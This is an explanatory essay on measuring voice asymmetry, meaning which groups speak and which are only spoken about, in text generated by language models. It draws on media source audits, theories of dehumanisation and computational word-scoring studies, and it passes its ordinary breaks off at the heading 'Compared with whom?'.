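# Who speaks and who is only spoken about in text generated by language models

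## What does it mean for a group to be spoken about but not to speak?

A person's voice in a text is the speech, writing or first-person viewpoint that the text assigns to them. A mention is any reference to the person, with or without speech. Texts often mention people without giving them a voice. For example, a newspaper article can mention refugees in every paragraph and quote only ministers. Researchers have long counted who speaks in newspapers, and the same counts work on text written by language models, the programs behind chatbots and automatic summaries. These counts can reveal differences between groups that are not obvious from the wording.

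Here are two invented reports of one eviction, each 80 words long.

> Bailiffs cleared a building on Marsh Lane on Tuesday, and eleven households left with their belongings. Irene Maddox, who had rented a second-floor flat there for nine years, said she had stopped paying in March because the boiler had failed and nobody had repaired it. "I put the rent in a separate account every month," she said. "I wanted the heating back." The council has offered the families rooms in a hostel for six weeks. The owner plans renovations.

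> Bailiffs cleared a building on Marsh Lane on Tuesday, and eleven households left with their belongings. Paul Ashby, the council's housing officer, said the tenants had fallen behind on rent after a long dispute about repairs. "The tenants were courteous throughout, and our staff helped them carry their furniture," he said. "They are decent people in a difficult position." The council has offered the families rooms in a hostel for six weeks. The owner plans renovations.

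A reader of the second report could not tell one tenant from another, and learns about the dispute only in an official's words. Ashby is a source there, someone who supplies statements, while the tenants are only subjects, the people the text is about. In the first report, Maddox is both a source and a subject. Neither report contains anything unkind about the tenants, and the second is if anything warmer, since nobody in the first calls them decent or courteous. Theories of dehumanisation offer reasons why the difference between source and subject might matter, but an auditor can count who fills each role without deciding whether those theories are right.

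### Six things to count

Five features separate the two reports or could have done so, and a sixth, first-person narration, turns up in stories and memoirs more than in news. Counted for the tenants alone, they come out like this:

| Feature | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions (leaving out pronouns) | 3 | 4 |
| Named individuals | 1 | 0 |
| Direct quotation: a person's words presented as spoken or written | 15 words | none |
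| Indirect quotation: what a person said, in the writer's words | 1 | none |
| Interiority: thoughts, feelings, perceptions, intentions and reasons | a reason and a wish | none |
| First-person narration | none | none |

The second report mentions tenants slightly more often, so anyone who counted only mentions would get the comparison backwards. The numbers also depend on small rules. Maddox's statement about the boiler counts twice, as an indirect quotation and as interiority, because it contains her reason for not paying. "Decent people" does not count as a mention, because Ashby uses it to describe people he has already mentioned. Another auditor might decide either case differently, which is fine as long as they apply the same rule to every text.

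Mentions are the odd one out, since a person can hardly have a name or a quotation in a text without appearing in it. Otherwise each feature can turn up alone:

- "The bailiffs gave Irene Maddox an hour to pack." She has a name, and no words or thoughts.
- "'Mind the stairs,' said a woman on the second floor." This is direct quotation from somebody nameless, about whose mind the reader learns next to nothing.
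- "One tenant said that the lift was out of order." The quotation is indirect, and again there is no name.
- "A man on the top floor remembered the winter when the pipes froze." He has an inner life and never opens his mouth.
- "I carried the boxes down at seven. The van came at eight." The whole text is the tenant's voice, yet a program that searched for quotation marks would find no speech at all.

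An auditor therefore has to report which of the six is missing. With a single score for "voice", the auditor would either treat the man with the frozen pipes and the woman on the stairs as the same case or leave one of them out.

### Van Dijk's counts

The question comes partly from research on how newspapers cover minorities. Teun van Dijk, a Dutch discourse analyst, examined several thousand British and Dutch news reports on ethnic affairs and described who was quoted in them in *Elite Discourse and Racism* (1993). White people who appeared in a report were quoted in more than half of cases, while members of minorities were quoted in about 20% of cases in the British press and 32% in the Dutch. Minority speakers were the only people quoted in just 3.8% of the British reports, and of 100 British articles on prejudice, one featured a minority speaker. Newspapers mostly quoted minority speakers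 on what van Dijk calls safe topics, such as religion and culture. He concluded that public debate on ethnic issues was largely "about them, and not with them".

For the first pair of figures, Van Dijk sensibly took only the reports in which members of a group already appeared and asked how often they also spoke, so a group could not score low merely because newspapers ignored it. But the figures don't compare people in similar positions. Reporters ring a minister or a chief constable because of the office, and most of the authorities they asked for comment were white. Van Dijk grants that this explains part of the gap, but he also has evidence that it doesn't explain all of it. Minority leaders might get fewer quotations than ordinary members of their groups, although reporters usually prefer official spokespeople. Reporters also passed over people who knew ethnic relations at first hand,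 although they normally favour knowledgeable sources. This evidence seems persuasive, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be between two people of equal rank.

His explanation is that journalists work to deadlines and rely on institutions that supply statements every day, such as ministries, courts and the police. Minority organisations had fewer press officers and held fewer press conferences, and white reporters tended to find their statements less credible. None of this requires a conspiracy, or even hostile reporters. Editors also choose whom to quote. Van Dijk (2012), in *Discourse power and symbolic elites*, counts them among the "symbolic elites" who control public discourse, and argues that they mostly interview and cite other members of those elites. He holds the press more responsible for its quotations than for its topics, because a newspaper can hardly ignore a riot or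 a parliamentary debate but can choose whom to ask about it.

Hostile coverage can also describe people sympathetically without quoting them. In *New(s) Racism*, a chapter published in 2000, van Dijk analyzed a full-page article on illegal immigration that the British tabloid the *Sun* ran in February 1989. Its headline announced an invasion by an army, yet the article also called the immigrants desperate and described them "slaving" behind bar counters, words that usually express sympathy. Among the people the *Sun* quoted, van Dijk lists an immigration officer, employers and the managing director of a café, but no immigrant worker. Military metaphors aside, the article distributes speech in the same way as the second eviction report.

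Being quoted does not always help the person quoted. Van Dijk points to reporters who put "claimed" or "alleged" in front of what minority speakers said about discrimination. He also describes a Dutch school textbook whose author quoted a man from the Antilles as saying he had never faced discrimination, which made the author's own view look better supported. A simple count of quotations would include both kinds as minority voices.

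### Spivak's question

The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak studied silence through colonial archives and the intellectuals who write about the oppressed. In *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988), she took the word "subaltern" from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. The historian Ranajit Guha, whose definition she discusses, used it for everyone in colonial India outside the foreign and Indian elites.

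Much of her argument depends on two meanings of "represent" for which German has separate verbs. *Vertreten* means to speak for someone, as a deputy does, and *darstellen* means to portray someone, as a painter does. She complains that the French philosophers Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze blurred the two. They said that the oppressed could speak for themselves and that intellectuals no longer represented anyone, but they went on portraying the oppressed in their own writing. In the second eviction report, Ashby portrays the tenants, and since nobody else speaks about their side of the dispute, he also stands in for them.

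Spivak's main case is sati, the burning of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres, which the British abolished in 1829. She sums up each side of the argument over it in one sentence. For the British, white men are saving brown women from brown men; for the custom's Indian defenders, the women wanted to die. Both sentences are about the widows, but neither comes from one of them. Police reports in the East India Company's records list the widows' names, grotesquely mistranscribed, and Spivak remarks that nobody could put together a "voice" from such a list. In the terms of the table above, the widows have mentions, names and even interiority, since the defenders assign them a wish to die, but they have no quotation of either kind. A high count for inner life may therefore only show that other people were confident about what somebody wanted.

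Spivak's last example is Bhuvaneswari Bhaduri, who hanged herself in Calcutta in 1926, aged sixteen or seventeen. She knew that people would suspect an illicit pregnancy, so, on Spivak's reading, she waited until she was menstruating, which ruled it out. Nearly ten years later it came out that she had belonged to a group in the armed struggle for independence and had agreed to carry out a political assassination but could not go through with it. When Spivak had a colleague ask the family decades afterwards, Bhaduri's nieces still put the death down to illicit love. Spivak's essay concludes that the subaltern cannot speak. She later called that "an inadvisable remark" in *Critique of Postcolonial Reason*, and said she had made it when this failure of communication had unnerved her.

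Bhaduri, whom Spivak's essay discusses, did send a message, but the people around her read it as a different one. Counting quotations would not detect this, because it can establish what speech a text attributes to people but not whether anyone understands it.

### Why one output proves little

A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. These probabilities come from training on very large amounts of text. The prompt is the text a user enters, such as a request for an 80-word news report about an eviction on Marsh Lane. To produce the report, the program draws one piece at random, with likelier pieces drawn more often, adds it to the text, recalculates the probabilities and draws again until the report is complete. The result is a sampled output, one of many that the same prompt could have produced.

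The words a model samples early in a text affect which words it is likely to sample later. If the second sentence happens to begin with a tenant's name, a quotation from her becomes likely. If it begins with "The council", an official may take up most of the remaining space, and 80 words seldom leave room for both people. The same model could therefore produce both eviction reports from the same prompt.

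A single pair of outputs can badly mislead. Suppose that a model quotes a tenant in 60% of its eviction reports, whoever the tenants are. If someone asks for one report about each of two groups, the chance that exactly one of them quotes a tenant is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. Nearly half of such comparisons would therefore show one group as silent, even though the model quotes both equally often. It is as easy to miss a real difference. If the true rates are 80% for one group and 40% for the other, 44% of pairs will show no difference, and 8% will show a difference in the wrong direction.

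Many programs let the user turn down the randomness so that the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. This makes the output more repeatable but not much more informative, because a minor rewording of the prompt, such as "a short news item" instead of "a news report", may change an early choice and therefore who speaks.

A group swap changes only the group that a prompt names or implies, for example from "Portuguese tenants" to "Scottish tenants". The auditor generates many outputs from each version and compares how often the tenants speak, though this comparison has its own statistical problems.

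Van Dijk's explanation of silence only partly applies to text generated by language models. A reporter who quotes no tenant may have tried to reach one and failed, but when a model invents an eviction there is nobody to reach, and it can generate a sentence from a tenant as easily as one from a housing officer. The model could still reproduce reporters' habits. If the reporters whose work went into the training text mostly quoted officials, the model will be more likely to generate quotations from officials. However many quotations it invents for tenants, none is testimony from a real tenant, so in Spivak's terms they are a portrait.

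A swap can estimate voice asymmetry, which is a difference between groups in how often or how fully their members speak when given comparable occasions to do so. The term is a descriptive label, not the name of a standard metric. The second eviction report alone is not evidence of voice asymmetry. A model might produce the same kind of report for tenants of every nationality, perhaps because the prompt asked for something like a council notice. Tenants in general might have cause to object to that, but it would not show that the model treats Portuguese tenants differently. The report becomes evidence of that only if the model quotes Scottish tenants more often when given the same arrears, broken boiler and housing officer.

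## Why might missing speech be a sign of dehumanisation, and why do word-based measures miss it?

Dehumanisation is the perception or treatment of people as less than human. Its best-known examples are blatant, such as Nazi writers calling Jews parasites and propagandists in Rwanda comparing Tutsis to snakes. A news report that leaves out the tenants' side of an eviction is very different from these, and the main theories of dehumanisation barely cover quotation. But they do describe the human qualities that people deny to those they dehumanise, and writers normally show some of those qualities through a person's speech, thoughts or feelings.

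### What people withhold from each other

In *Dehumanization* (2006), the psychologist Nick Haslam complained that most writers on the subject had never explained what humanness was. He distinguished two meanings. "Uniquely human" characteristics, such as refinement, rationality and moral sensibility, separate people from animals. "Human nature" covers whatever is typical of people, even if animals share it, such as warmth or curiosity. Denying a group the uniquely human characteristics means seeing its members as animal-like, which Haslam calls animalistic dehumanisation. Denying them human nature means seeing them as objects or machines, which he calls mechanistic dehumanisation. He thought both could occur in everyday life, without conflict or intense dislike. The eviction report that quotes only the housing officer, Paul Ashby, could therefore be dehumanising even though it is entirely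 friendly.

Neither Haslam nor the other theorists in this section proposed counting quotations, so these predictions are inferences from their theories. If a writer dehumanises a group in the animalistic way, its members should have little reasoned speech, quoted or reported, because people tend to list language and higher thought among uniquely human traits. If the dehumanisation is mechanistic, they might speak, but their feelings and wishes should be missing. This fits well with Haslam's medical examples, in which critics of modern medicine complain that doctors neglect the patient's own experience in favour of information from machines. The written equivalent would be a case summary full of test results that never mentions the patient's pain.

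Haslam summarises a narrower claim by the psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and his colleagues. People attribute primary emotions, which humans share with animals, about equally to their own group and to others, but they attribute secondary emotions such as pride, guilt and remorse more readily to their own group. Leyens called this infrahumanisation. Favouritism doesn't explain it, because it applies to both pleasant and unpleasant emotions. An auditor who counted all emotions together would not notice if tenants from one group in generated stories were frightened as often as tenants from another but ashamed or proud less often.

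*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) found that people perceive minds along two dimensions, experience and agency. According to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*, experience includes the capacity for hunger, fear, pain and pride, while agency includes self-control, planning, thought and communication. Text about a group seen as low in agency should therefore lack its members' words and reasons, but it could still describe their hunger and fear. A famine appeal that describes starving families and quotes only an aid worker would fit this pattern. Text about a group seen as low in experience would give its members' words and plans but not their feelings. The absence of feelings from a text proves very little by itself, since Ashby speaks in his report without expressing any feeling of his own, and few readers would say that the report dehumanises him.

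These categories are not settled either. Weisman, Dweck and Markman argued in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (2017) that it was premature to divide mental life into experience and agency. The theories also sort the same emotions differently. Leyens classes pride as a secondary emotion, while Gray and her co-authors put it under experience, together with hunger.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of the objectification of women fits the silent tenants most closely. Haslam lists its seven components. One is denial of subjectivity, the belief that somebody's experiences and feelings don't need attention. In a text, this would mean no inner life and no first-person narration. Another is fungibility, treating people as interchangeable with others of their type, which would mean no names. Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist who studied mass violence, likewise thought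 that dehumanisation denies people an identity as distinguishable individuals who can make choices. Ashby's tenants are nameless and have merely "fallen behind", whereas Irene Maddox, the tenant in the other eviction report, is named and has decided to withhold her rent.

### Malicious minds

These theories all concern how people perceive one another, not how they write about one another. The psychologists Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske found a link between the two: adults used fewer words for mental states when they described the daily activities of homeless people and drug addicts. Yet people who despise addicts often say a lot about addicts' minds, calling them greedy and accusing them of lacking self-control.

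That example comes from Harriet Over (2020), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, who doubts that hatred usually works by denying people a mind. She points out that Nazi propagandists accused Jews of cunning and malice and called them criminals and traitors, words that make little sense for a rat. One 1939 tract used both "parasites" and "swindlers". Over thinks psychologists overlooked this because Haslam's lists of human attributes include civility and warmth but not spite or disloyalty. The lists came out this way because he asked people how humans differ from other species and what is characteristic of humans. She suggests that greed and jealousy would have come up if he had asked how humans differ from angels.

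Over also argues that people who believe a group schemes against them will see it as a threat and hold it morally responsible, which can make violence against it look like justice. White mobs in the American South often presented lynching as punishment of the guilty. She therefore warns that encouraging people to reflect on a hated group's humanity could backfire if they reflect on its supposed malice.

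A hateful text can give its targets plenty of speech, as well as thoughts. *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery first published in Russia in 1903, consists of speeches in which invented Jewish leaders explain their plan to rule the world. Its Jewish characters have more voice than anyone else in it by any count of quotations or first-person narration.

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, replied that Over was attacking "an unrecognizable straw man". They said that nobody in the field claims people take other groups for literal animals or deny them every human attribute. They described dehumanisation as a matter of degree, in which people see some humans as lesser humans. They also left spite and disloyalty out of their measures on purpose, because these words express dislike. Including them would make it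 impossible to tell dehumanisation from ordinary prejudice, although the two are only moderately correlated. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, argued that Over mainly attacks an exaggerated version of the research, but that her suggestions raise questions the field needs.

The point about degree seems right, and it suits an audit because voice asymmetry is also a matter of degree. But I don't think the reply solves the problem for anyone who counts thoughts in texts.

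Vaes and his co-authors keep spite out of their measures, so a group can score low on refinement even when people credit it with a great deal of cunning. An auditor needs to count malicious intentions separately, because adding them to the group's other thoughts and intentions would make the cunning look like generous treatment.

### Absent, disbelieved or unquoted

Two other problems are easy to confuse with dehumanisation. One is under-representation, where a group appears too rarely by some standard, such as its share of the population. Suppose a model writes 1,000 eviction stories and only five are about Portuguese tenants. If the tenants speak in four of those five, and tenants of other nationalities also speak in 80% of their stories, the Portuguese may be under-represented, but there is no sign of voice asymmetry. Voice asymmetry can also occur without under-representation, and more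 mentions alone would not have given the minorities in van Dijk's newspapers a voice.

The other is testimonial injustice. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) for cases in which a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice about her identity, even though she may have spoken at length. The "claimed" that van Dijk noticed before minority speakers' words is an example if the reporter chose it out of prejudice. The reporter need not think the speaker less than human, since people generally assume that a suspected liar has an active mind. The two problems overlap when a reporter doesn't ask someone at all because of prejudice, which Fricker treats as pre-emptive testimonial injustice. In generated text, the term fits best when a model summarises what real people said.

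### Turning theories into word scores

Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, wanted to study dehumanisation in far more text than anyone could read closely. They drew on the psychological literature for four components that a program could look for: negative evaluation of a group, denial of agency, moral disgust and comparison with vermin. They also mention Nussbaum's denial of subjectivity but did not measure it.

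Some of Mendelsohn and colleagues' measures rely on a lexicon, a list of words scored by human raters. One lexicon gives 20,000 English words a valence between 0 and 1, from very unpleasant to very pleasant. To measure negative evaluation, a program finds every paragraph that contains a label for the group, such as "gay", and averages the valence of its words. They recognise that this is crude. The sentence "A violently attacked B" has a low average valence, although its writer may well sympathise with B.

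They therefore added connotation frames, which are scores for what a verb implies about its subject and its object. For "attack", the lexicon scores the writer's attitude as −0.6 towards the attacker and +0.23 towards the victim. A related lexicon of nearly 2,000 verbs labels the agency of the subject. For example, someone who searches for a thing has high agency, and someone who waits for it has low agency. The program takes the sentences whose subject includes the group's label and calculates the share with a high-agency verb.

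The remaining measures use word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. Mendelsohn and colleagues computed theirs with a program called word2vec, which adjusts the numbers until they are good at predicting which other words occur nearby, in this case within ten words. Words that keep similar company end up with similar vectors. Cosine similarity expresses how close two vectors **a** and **b** are:

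cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

For the vermin measure, the program averages the vectors of words such as "vermin", "rats" and "cockroaches", giving common words more weight, and compares the average with the vector for "gay". It measures disgust the same way, using a list of more than thirty words and stems that includes "sin" and "pervert". Embeddings also give a second way to measure evaluation and agency. The program finds the 500 words nearest to the group's label, then averages their valence to measure evaluation and their dominance to measure agency. Dominance is high for "powerful" and low for "frail".

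### "Gay" and "homosexual" in the *New York Times*

Mendelsohn and colleagues applied all this to the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2015, including almost 94,000 paragraphs that mentioned LGBTQ people. On every measure, "gay" appeared in better company than "homosexual" over the period as a whole. The two words also developed differently:

| Measure | "Gay" | "Homosexual" |
|---|---|---|
| Valence of paragraphs | rose | rose overall, with no clear change after 2000 |
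| Writer's attitude, judged by verbs | rose | fell |
| Valence of the 500 nearest words | rose | fell slightly |
| Share of high-agency verbs | fell | fell about twice as fast |
| Dominance of the 500 nearest words | rose | no clear change |
| Distance from disgust | grew | no clear change overall, shrank after 2000 |
| Distance from vermin | grew | no clear change |

In 2015 the words nearest to "gay" included "marriage" and "equality", while those nearest to "homosexual" included "bestiality" and "infanticide". This is strong evidence that the two labels had diverged. The evidence on agency is weaker, because the group called "gay" lost agency when measured by its verbs but gained some when measured by its neighbouring words.

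The *Times*'s style rules complicate the comparison between "gay" and "homosexual". The paper began to use "gay" outside quotations only in 1987. By 2013 it allowed "homosexual" only in references to sexual activity or clinical orientation, and in quotations and paraphrases. Part of the difference between the words may therefore be a difference between speakers, since in 2015 the paper was often quoting or paraphrasing someone else when it printed "homosexual". Mendelsohn and colleagues deliberately kept quotations in their data because a newspaper chooses whom to quote, but their measures don't record who is speaking. The researchers also recruited people to check the embedding measures, and for this they had to sort the paragraphs by hand, according to whether the main view belonged to the author, someone quoted or someone only mentioned.

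### Scoring the two evictions

Three of the six sentences are identical in the two eviction reports, and the others deal with the same rent and repairs, so the average valence of the two would probably be close. Ashby's report might even score higher, because it contains "courteous" and "decent". Neither report contains a word for vermin or disgust. Embeddings need much more text than this, but in thousands of reports of either kind, "tenants" would appear near "rent", "repairs" and "council", and its nearest words in the embedding would have similar valence and dominance. The connotation frames for the writer's attitude could not be applied, because neither report uses a word such as "tenants" or "families" as the subject or object of a verb that has a direct object.

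Suppose we change Maddox's report so that Ashby speaks her lines for her: "She put the rent in a separate account every month," he said. "She wanted the heating back." Maddox no longer speaks, but almost every word stays the same, and so does almost every score. She even keeps her wish, much as the widows in Spivak's colonial records had wishes that other people assigned to them.

The agency measure comes closest to detecting the difference between the original reports. Maddox stopped paying and put the money aside, which are decisions, whereas Ashby's tenants fell behind. But the program would have to identify Maddox as a tenant. Mendelsohn and colleagues searched for group labels, and a search for "tenants" would find Ashby's report but miss Maddox's, which uses her name and never the word "tenant". Even a program that could follow names and pronouns would measure what she does and not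 whether she speaks, so it would give her nearly the same agency if Ashby told the whole story.

Mendelsohn and colleagues found a similar failure in their own data. A 1996 article reported the view of Orthodox rabbinical groups that "homosexual relationships violate Jewish law". The program counted this sentence as giving gay people agency because "violate" is a high-agency verb. Mendelsohn and colleagues observed that the debate in the article seemed "devoid of input from LGBTQ people", but none of their scores could have detected that missing voice.

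Word-based scores can also mislead when an auditor swaps one group's name for another. The valence lexicon rates "homosexual" at 0.333 and "heterosexual" at 0.561, so swapping them changes the average even if the model writes the same story about both. Mendelsohn and colleagues removed the LGBTQ labels before scoring paragraphs, and an auditor would have to remove both groups' names.

Caporusso, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Analysis of the Dehumanisation of Migrants from Syria and Ukraine*, adapted the method to about 17,000 Slovene news articles from two periods, 2015–16 and 2022–23. They expected the language to be less dehumanising in the later period, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the word for migrants had moved closer to both disgust and vermin. Within the later period, paragraphs that mentioned Ukraine were more positive than the rest and less associated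 with disgust, but no less associated with vermin. They conclude that the press dehumanised Ukrainians less than other migrants, but these results only partly support that conclusion.

For agency, they found no difference in either comparison. They measured it by the dominance of neighbouring words, but the lexicon contained only about 20% to 34% of those words. They also acknowledge that the measure can't show whose agency a sentence denies and may be too blunt for the purpose. Their result therefore doesn't show whether Ukrainians spoke more often than other refugees in the Slovene press. A low valence score also didn't always mean that a paragraph was negative about migrants. When a Slovene speaker read the 20 lowest-scoring paragraphs, only nine were, and some of the others described migrants' suffering with sympathy.

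### Detectors and the examples they learn from

A program can also learn from labelled examples instead of following fixed word scores. Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024), in *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, collected about 565,000 passages from film and television subtitles and political web forums. Two annotators labelled 918 further passages as dehumanising or not. A passage counted as dehumanising if it contained negative evaluation of a group, denial of agency, moral disgust, an animal metaphor or objectification.

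They compared detectors by F1, which combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged passages that really are dehumanising, with recall (*R*), the share of dehumanising passages that the detector flags:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A baseline that used keywords and average valence reached an F1 of 0.36. It found three quarters of the dehumanising passages, but three quarters of what it flagged was harmless. HateBERT, a language model trained on hate speech, reached 0.59 after Engelmann and colleagues trained it further on their labelled passages. This improvement shows that context helps. Both scores are rough because the annotators often disagreed, and they agreed that a passage was dehumanising in only 55 cases. About 42% of those were animal metaphors, and six (11%) were denials of agency.

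Even those six are unlikely to resemble the silent tenants. To explain denial of agency to the annotators, Engelmann and colleagues invented examples such as "You are so stupid, you can't even think for yourself!" That example openly insults someone's ability to think, but a writer can leave out what the tenants think without insulting anyone.

The way the passages were collected makes omission even harder to find. Each passage had to contain a keyword, such as a slur or the name of an animal or group, but no word is typical of an omission. A passage about immigrants could be included because "immigrants" is a keyword, but the subtitle passages were only five sentences long, too short to show whether an immigrant spoke elsewhere in the film. If the passage was polite, the annotators had no category for the missing speech and would have answered "no". A classifier trained on such labels learns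 to label polite omission as harmless. To collect examples of omission, researchers would have to choose texts by the event they describe, such as an eviction, keep them whole and mark who speaks in each.

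## How do journalists and media researchers count who gets to speak?

Media researchers have been marking who speaks in whole news stories for decades, mostly by hand. This kind of count is a source audit. An auditor chooses a sample of stories, decides which people in them to count, gives each person a role and a group, and compares each group's share with some standard. *Media content monitoring* (2020), Free Press Unlimited's guide for newsrooms, adds the steps of writing the rules into a code book and training the coders, who read the stories and fill in the answers. A small choice at any of these steps can change the result a lot.

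### One day of the world's news

The largest source audit is the Global Media Monitoring Project, coordinated by the World Association for Christian Communication (WACC). Every five years since 1995, volunteers have coded the news of a single day. *Who Makes the News?* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025) covers the latest round, on 6 May 2025, which included 30,049 stories from 94 countries and 58,563 people in those stories. In newspapers and on radio and television, women made up 26% of the people shown, quoted or mentioned, up from 17% in 1995. Seven percentage points of that nine-point rise came by 2010. On news websites, women made up 29% in 2025.

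For newspapers, most teams followed the Global Media Monitoring Project's *Media sampling guide* (2025) and picked only printed dailies, leaving out weekend papers, news magazines and specialist titles. A single day's news can also be unrepresentative. Women's share of the people in social and legal stories fell from 32% in 2020 to 27% in 2025. That category includes religion, and the conclave to elect a new pope was due to open on 7 May. All cardinals are men, so coverage of the conclave may explain some of the fall.

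Macharia and colleagues combine the countries' results using square-root weights, so a country with 100 times the population of another counts for roughly ten times as much. Normally, two coders would read the same stories to measure how often they disagree, but the project was too big for that. Nobody knows how large its coding errors are, so a change of a point or two between rounds means little.

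The rule about whom to count matters even more for groups that don't speak in the news. WACC's *A short guide to monitoring migration news reporting* (2021) reprints the instructions from an audit of refugee coverage. Coders counted everyone the reporter interviewed or quoted, and anyone the story was about, even if that person never spoke. But they counted only individuals, so they left out a group of nurses or soldiers.

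Under this rule, the first report of the Marsh Lane eviction contains one person, Irene Maddox, and the second also contains one, the housing officer Paul Ashby. An auditor who pooled the two reports would count two people, both of whom speak, and would miss the silent tenants in the second. The rule makes sense for an audit of gender, since a group often has no single gender to record, but it discards much of the evidence about who is only spoken about.

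### Presence, role and quotation

The project's coders also recorded each person's role in the story. The table gives women's share of the people in each role in 2025.

| Role | What the person does in the story | Newspapers, radio and television | News websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The story is about them, or about something they did or said | 24% | 29% |
| Spokesperson | Speaks for another person, a group or an organisation | 23% | 25% |
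| Expert or commentator | Comments from specialist knowledge | 23% | 28% |
| Personal experience | Comments from their own experience | 42% | 39% |
| Eyewitness | Describes what they observed directly | 35% | 34% |
| Popular opinion | Stands for the ordinary citizen, as in a street interview | 45% | 40% |

The 40% is the share of women among people who give popular opinion, which is different from the share of women who give it. People often misread these percentages. Macharia and colleagues themselves, for example, write that giving popular opinion is the most common function of women in online news, and UN Women, which supported the project, announced in a press release that the media quote women more often as eyewitnesses than as experts. Neither claim follows from the table. Suppose a day's news contains 100 street interviews, 45 of them with women, and 1,000 experts, 230 of them women.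 Women would make up 45% of the street interviews and only 23% of the experts, yet about five times as many women would appear as experts. The table does show that in newspapers, radio and television, men outnumber women by more than three to one among experts but only slightly in street interviews.

In 2025 newspapers directly quoted 53% of the women who appeared in them and 50% of the men. For websites the figures were 46% and 45%. Women are a small share of the people newspapers quote almost entirely because they are a small share of the people who appear. Out of 1,000 people in newspapers, about 260 would be women and 740 men. At the 2025 rates, newspapers would quote 138 of the women and 370 of the men, so women would be 27% of the people quoted, compared with 26% of everyone who appeared.

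The newspapers van Dijk studied, by contrast, quoted minorities less often than white people even when minorities appeared in the coverage. An audit that reported only each group's share of all quotations would not show the difference between the two cases.

People can be visible in the news without being heard. Newspapers printed photographs of 31% of the women in their stories and 23% of the men. Across newspapers, radio and television, 10% of the women in the news appeared as victims, compared with 5% of the men.

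### Does counting change who speaks?

Newsrooms that audit themselves usually hope to change whom they invite to speak. At the BBC, the presenter Ros Atkins started the 50:50 project on his own news programme in 2017, and other teams later joined. They count the women and men among their contributors but leave out people they had to include, such as a prime minister making an announcement. This is a sensible way for a team to judge its own choices, but it means that a programme can reach 50% while men still do most of the talking. The BBC has reported large increases in the share of women among participating teams' contributors. But the teams chose to join and did their own counting, so it is hard to separate the effect of counting from the teams' enthusiasm.

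The American broadcaster NPR has tracked the race and gender of sources on its main weekday news programmes since about 2013. Five years later, most of the sources were still white, and most were men.

Globally, women's share in newspapers, radio and television has risen by only two percentage points since 2010. The project had already acknowledged in its report for 2000 that it was hard to tell how much of any change monitoring had caused. Macharia and colleagues also describe a 2022 study of 3,539 political news items in Austria, which found no evidence that guidelines on gender-sensitive news had affected how often women appeared.

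The reporter's gender may matter more. Women made up 29% of the people in stories by women and 24% in stories by men. Some of this gap could come from differences in the topics they cover. Women reported only 17% of sports stories, and sport had the smallest share of women among its subjects and sources.

### Asking, looking up and guessing

To record a source's identity, an auditor can ask the person, consult a public record or guess. Asking is the best way to learn how people describe themselves, but some decline to answer and others have died. Public records, such as a biography on an employer's website, cover professors and ministers far better than tenants, and they go out of date. Guesses from a name, voice or photograph are possible for nearly everyone, but they reflect how the person looks or sounds to the coder. An auditor can only guess the identity of a tenant invented by a language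 model, because nothing about her exists outside the text.

Coders for the Global Media Monitoring Project rely on what they can see or read in the story. According to the project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they count a person as a minority if the person is "depicted as part of a minority group". Taken literally, this leaves out a surgeon from a minority if the story never indicates her background. By this measure, minorities made up 5% of the people in newspapers, radio and television (2% women and 3% men) and 9% on news websites (4% women and 5% men). Macharia and colleagues call this severe under-representation, but they don't compare it with minorities' share of the population. They break quotation down by sex but not by minority status, so we can't use their figures to answer van Dijk's question of whether minorities speak when they do appear.

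Using computers to guess speakers' gender allows much larger samples. In *Gender and Prestige Bias in Coronavirus News Reporting*, Dorn, Ma and colleagues (2023) studied 66,368 articles about Covid-19 published between January and July 2020 by six American outlets, from the *Huffington Post* to Breitbart. Using software that finds quotations, including the Gender Gap Tracker, they collected 89,130 pairs of a speaker and an organisation. Another program looked up each speaker's first name in a list of about 45,000 names and assigned the gender that most often goes with that name.

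Women made up 24% of expert mentions when Dorn and colleagues counted a person each time an outlet quoted them, and 31% when they counted each expert once. The outlets evidently went back to the same men more often than to the same women. Of the six outlets, the *New York Times* came closest to balance, with 39 women quoted for every 100 men, and Breitbart was furthest from it, with 26.

The weakest part of this count is its treatment of people whose gender the program couldn't identify. Even after Dorn and colleagues labelled the most frequent names by hand, 26.4% of the extracted sentences contained nobody with an identifiable gender, and they left these sentences out when calculating women's 24% share. If every missing speaker were a man, women's share would be about 18%, and if every one were a woman, it would be about 44%. Neither extreme is likely, but the gaps weren't random, because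 many of the names the program marked as androgynous were Asian. Dorn and colleagues also cite evidence that software recognises women's names as names less reliably than men's, which would make the count of women too low.

Dorn and colleagues also defined "experts" loosely. The software counted anyone whose quotation appeared in the same sentence as an organisation. When they checked the results from 100 articles by hand, only 64.7% were correct. Errors often arose because a phrase such as "told Fox News" made the outlet look like the speaker's employer. Donald Trump could count as an expert, and they suggest that he and Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, may be among the men whom journalists quoted repeatedly. They compare women's 24% with the 73% of American graduate degrees in public health that women earned in 2017, which is a fair standard for epidemiologists but not for politicians.

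An earlier team, whose work they cite, went through 4,463 articles from nine American news sources by hand and found that 35.9% of 2,297 experts were women. That figure is probably more accurate for experts in the ordinary sense, although it covers only the first half of April 2020.

### Compared with whom?

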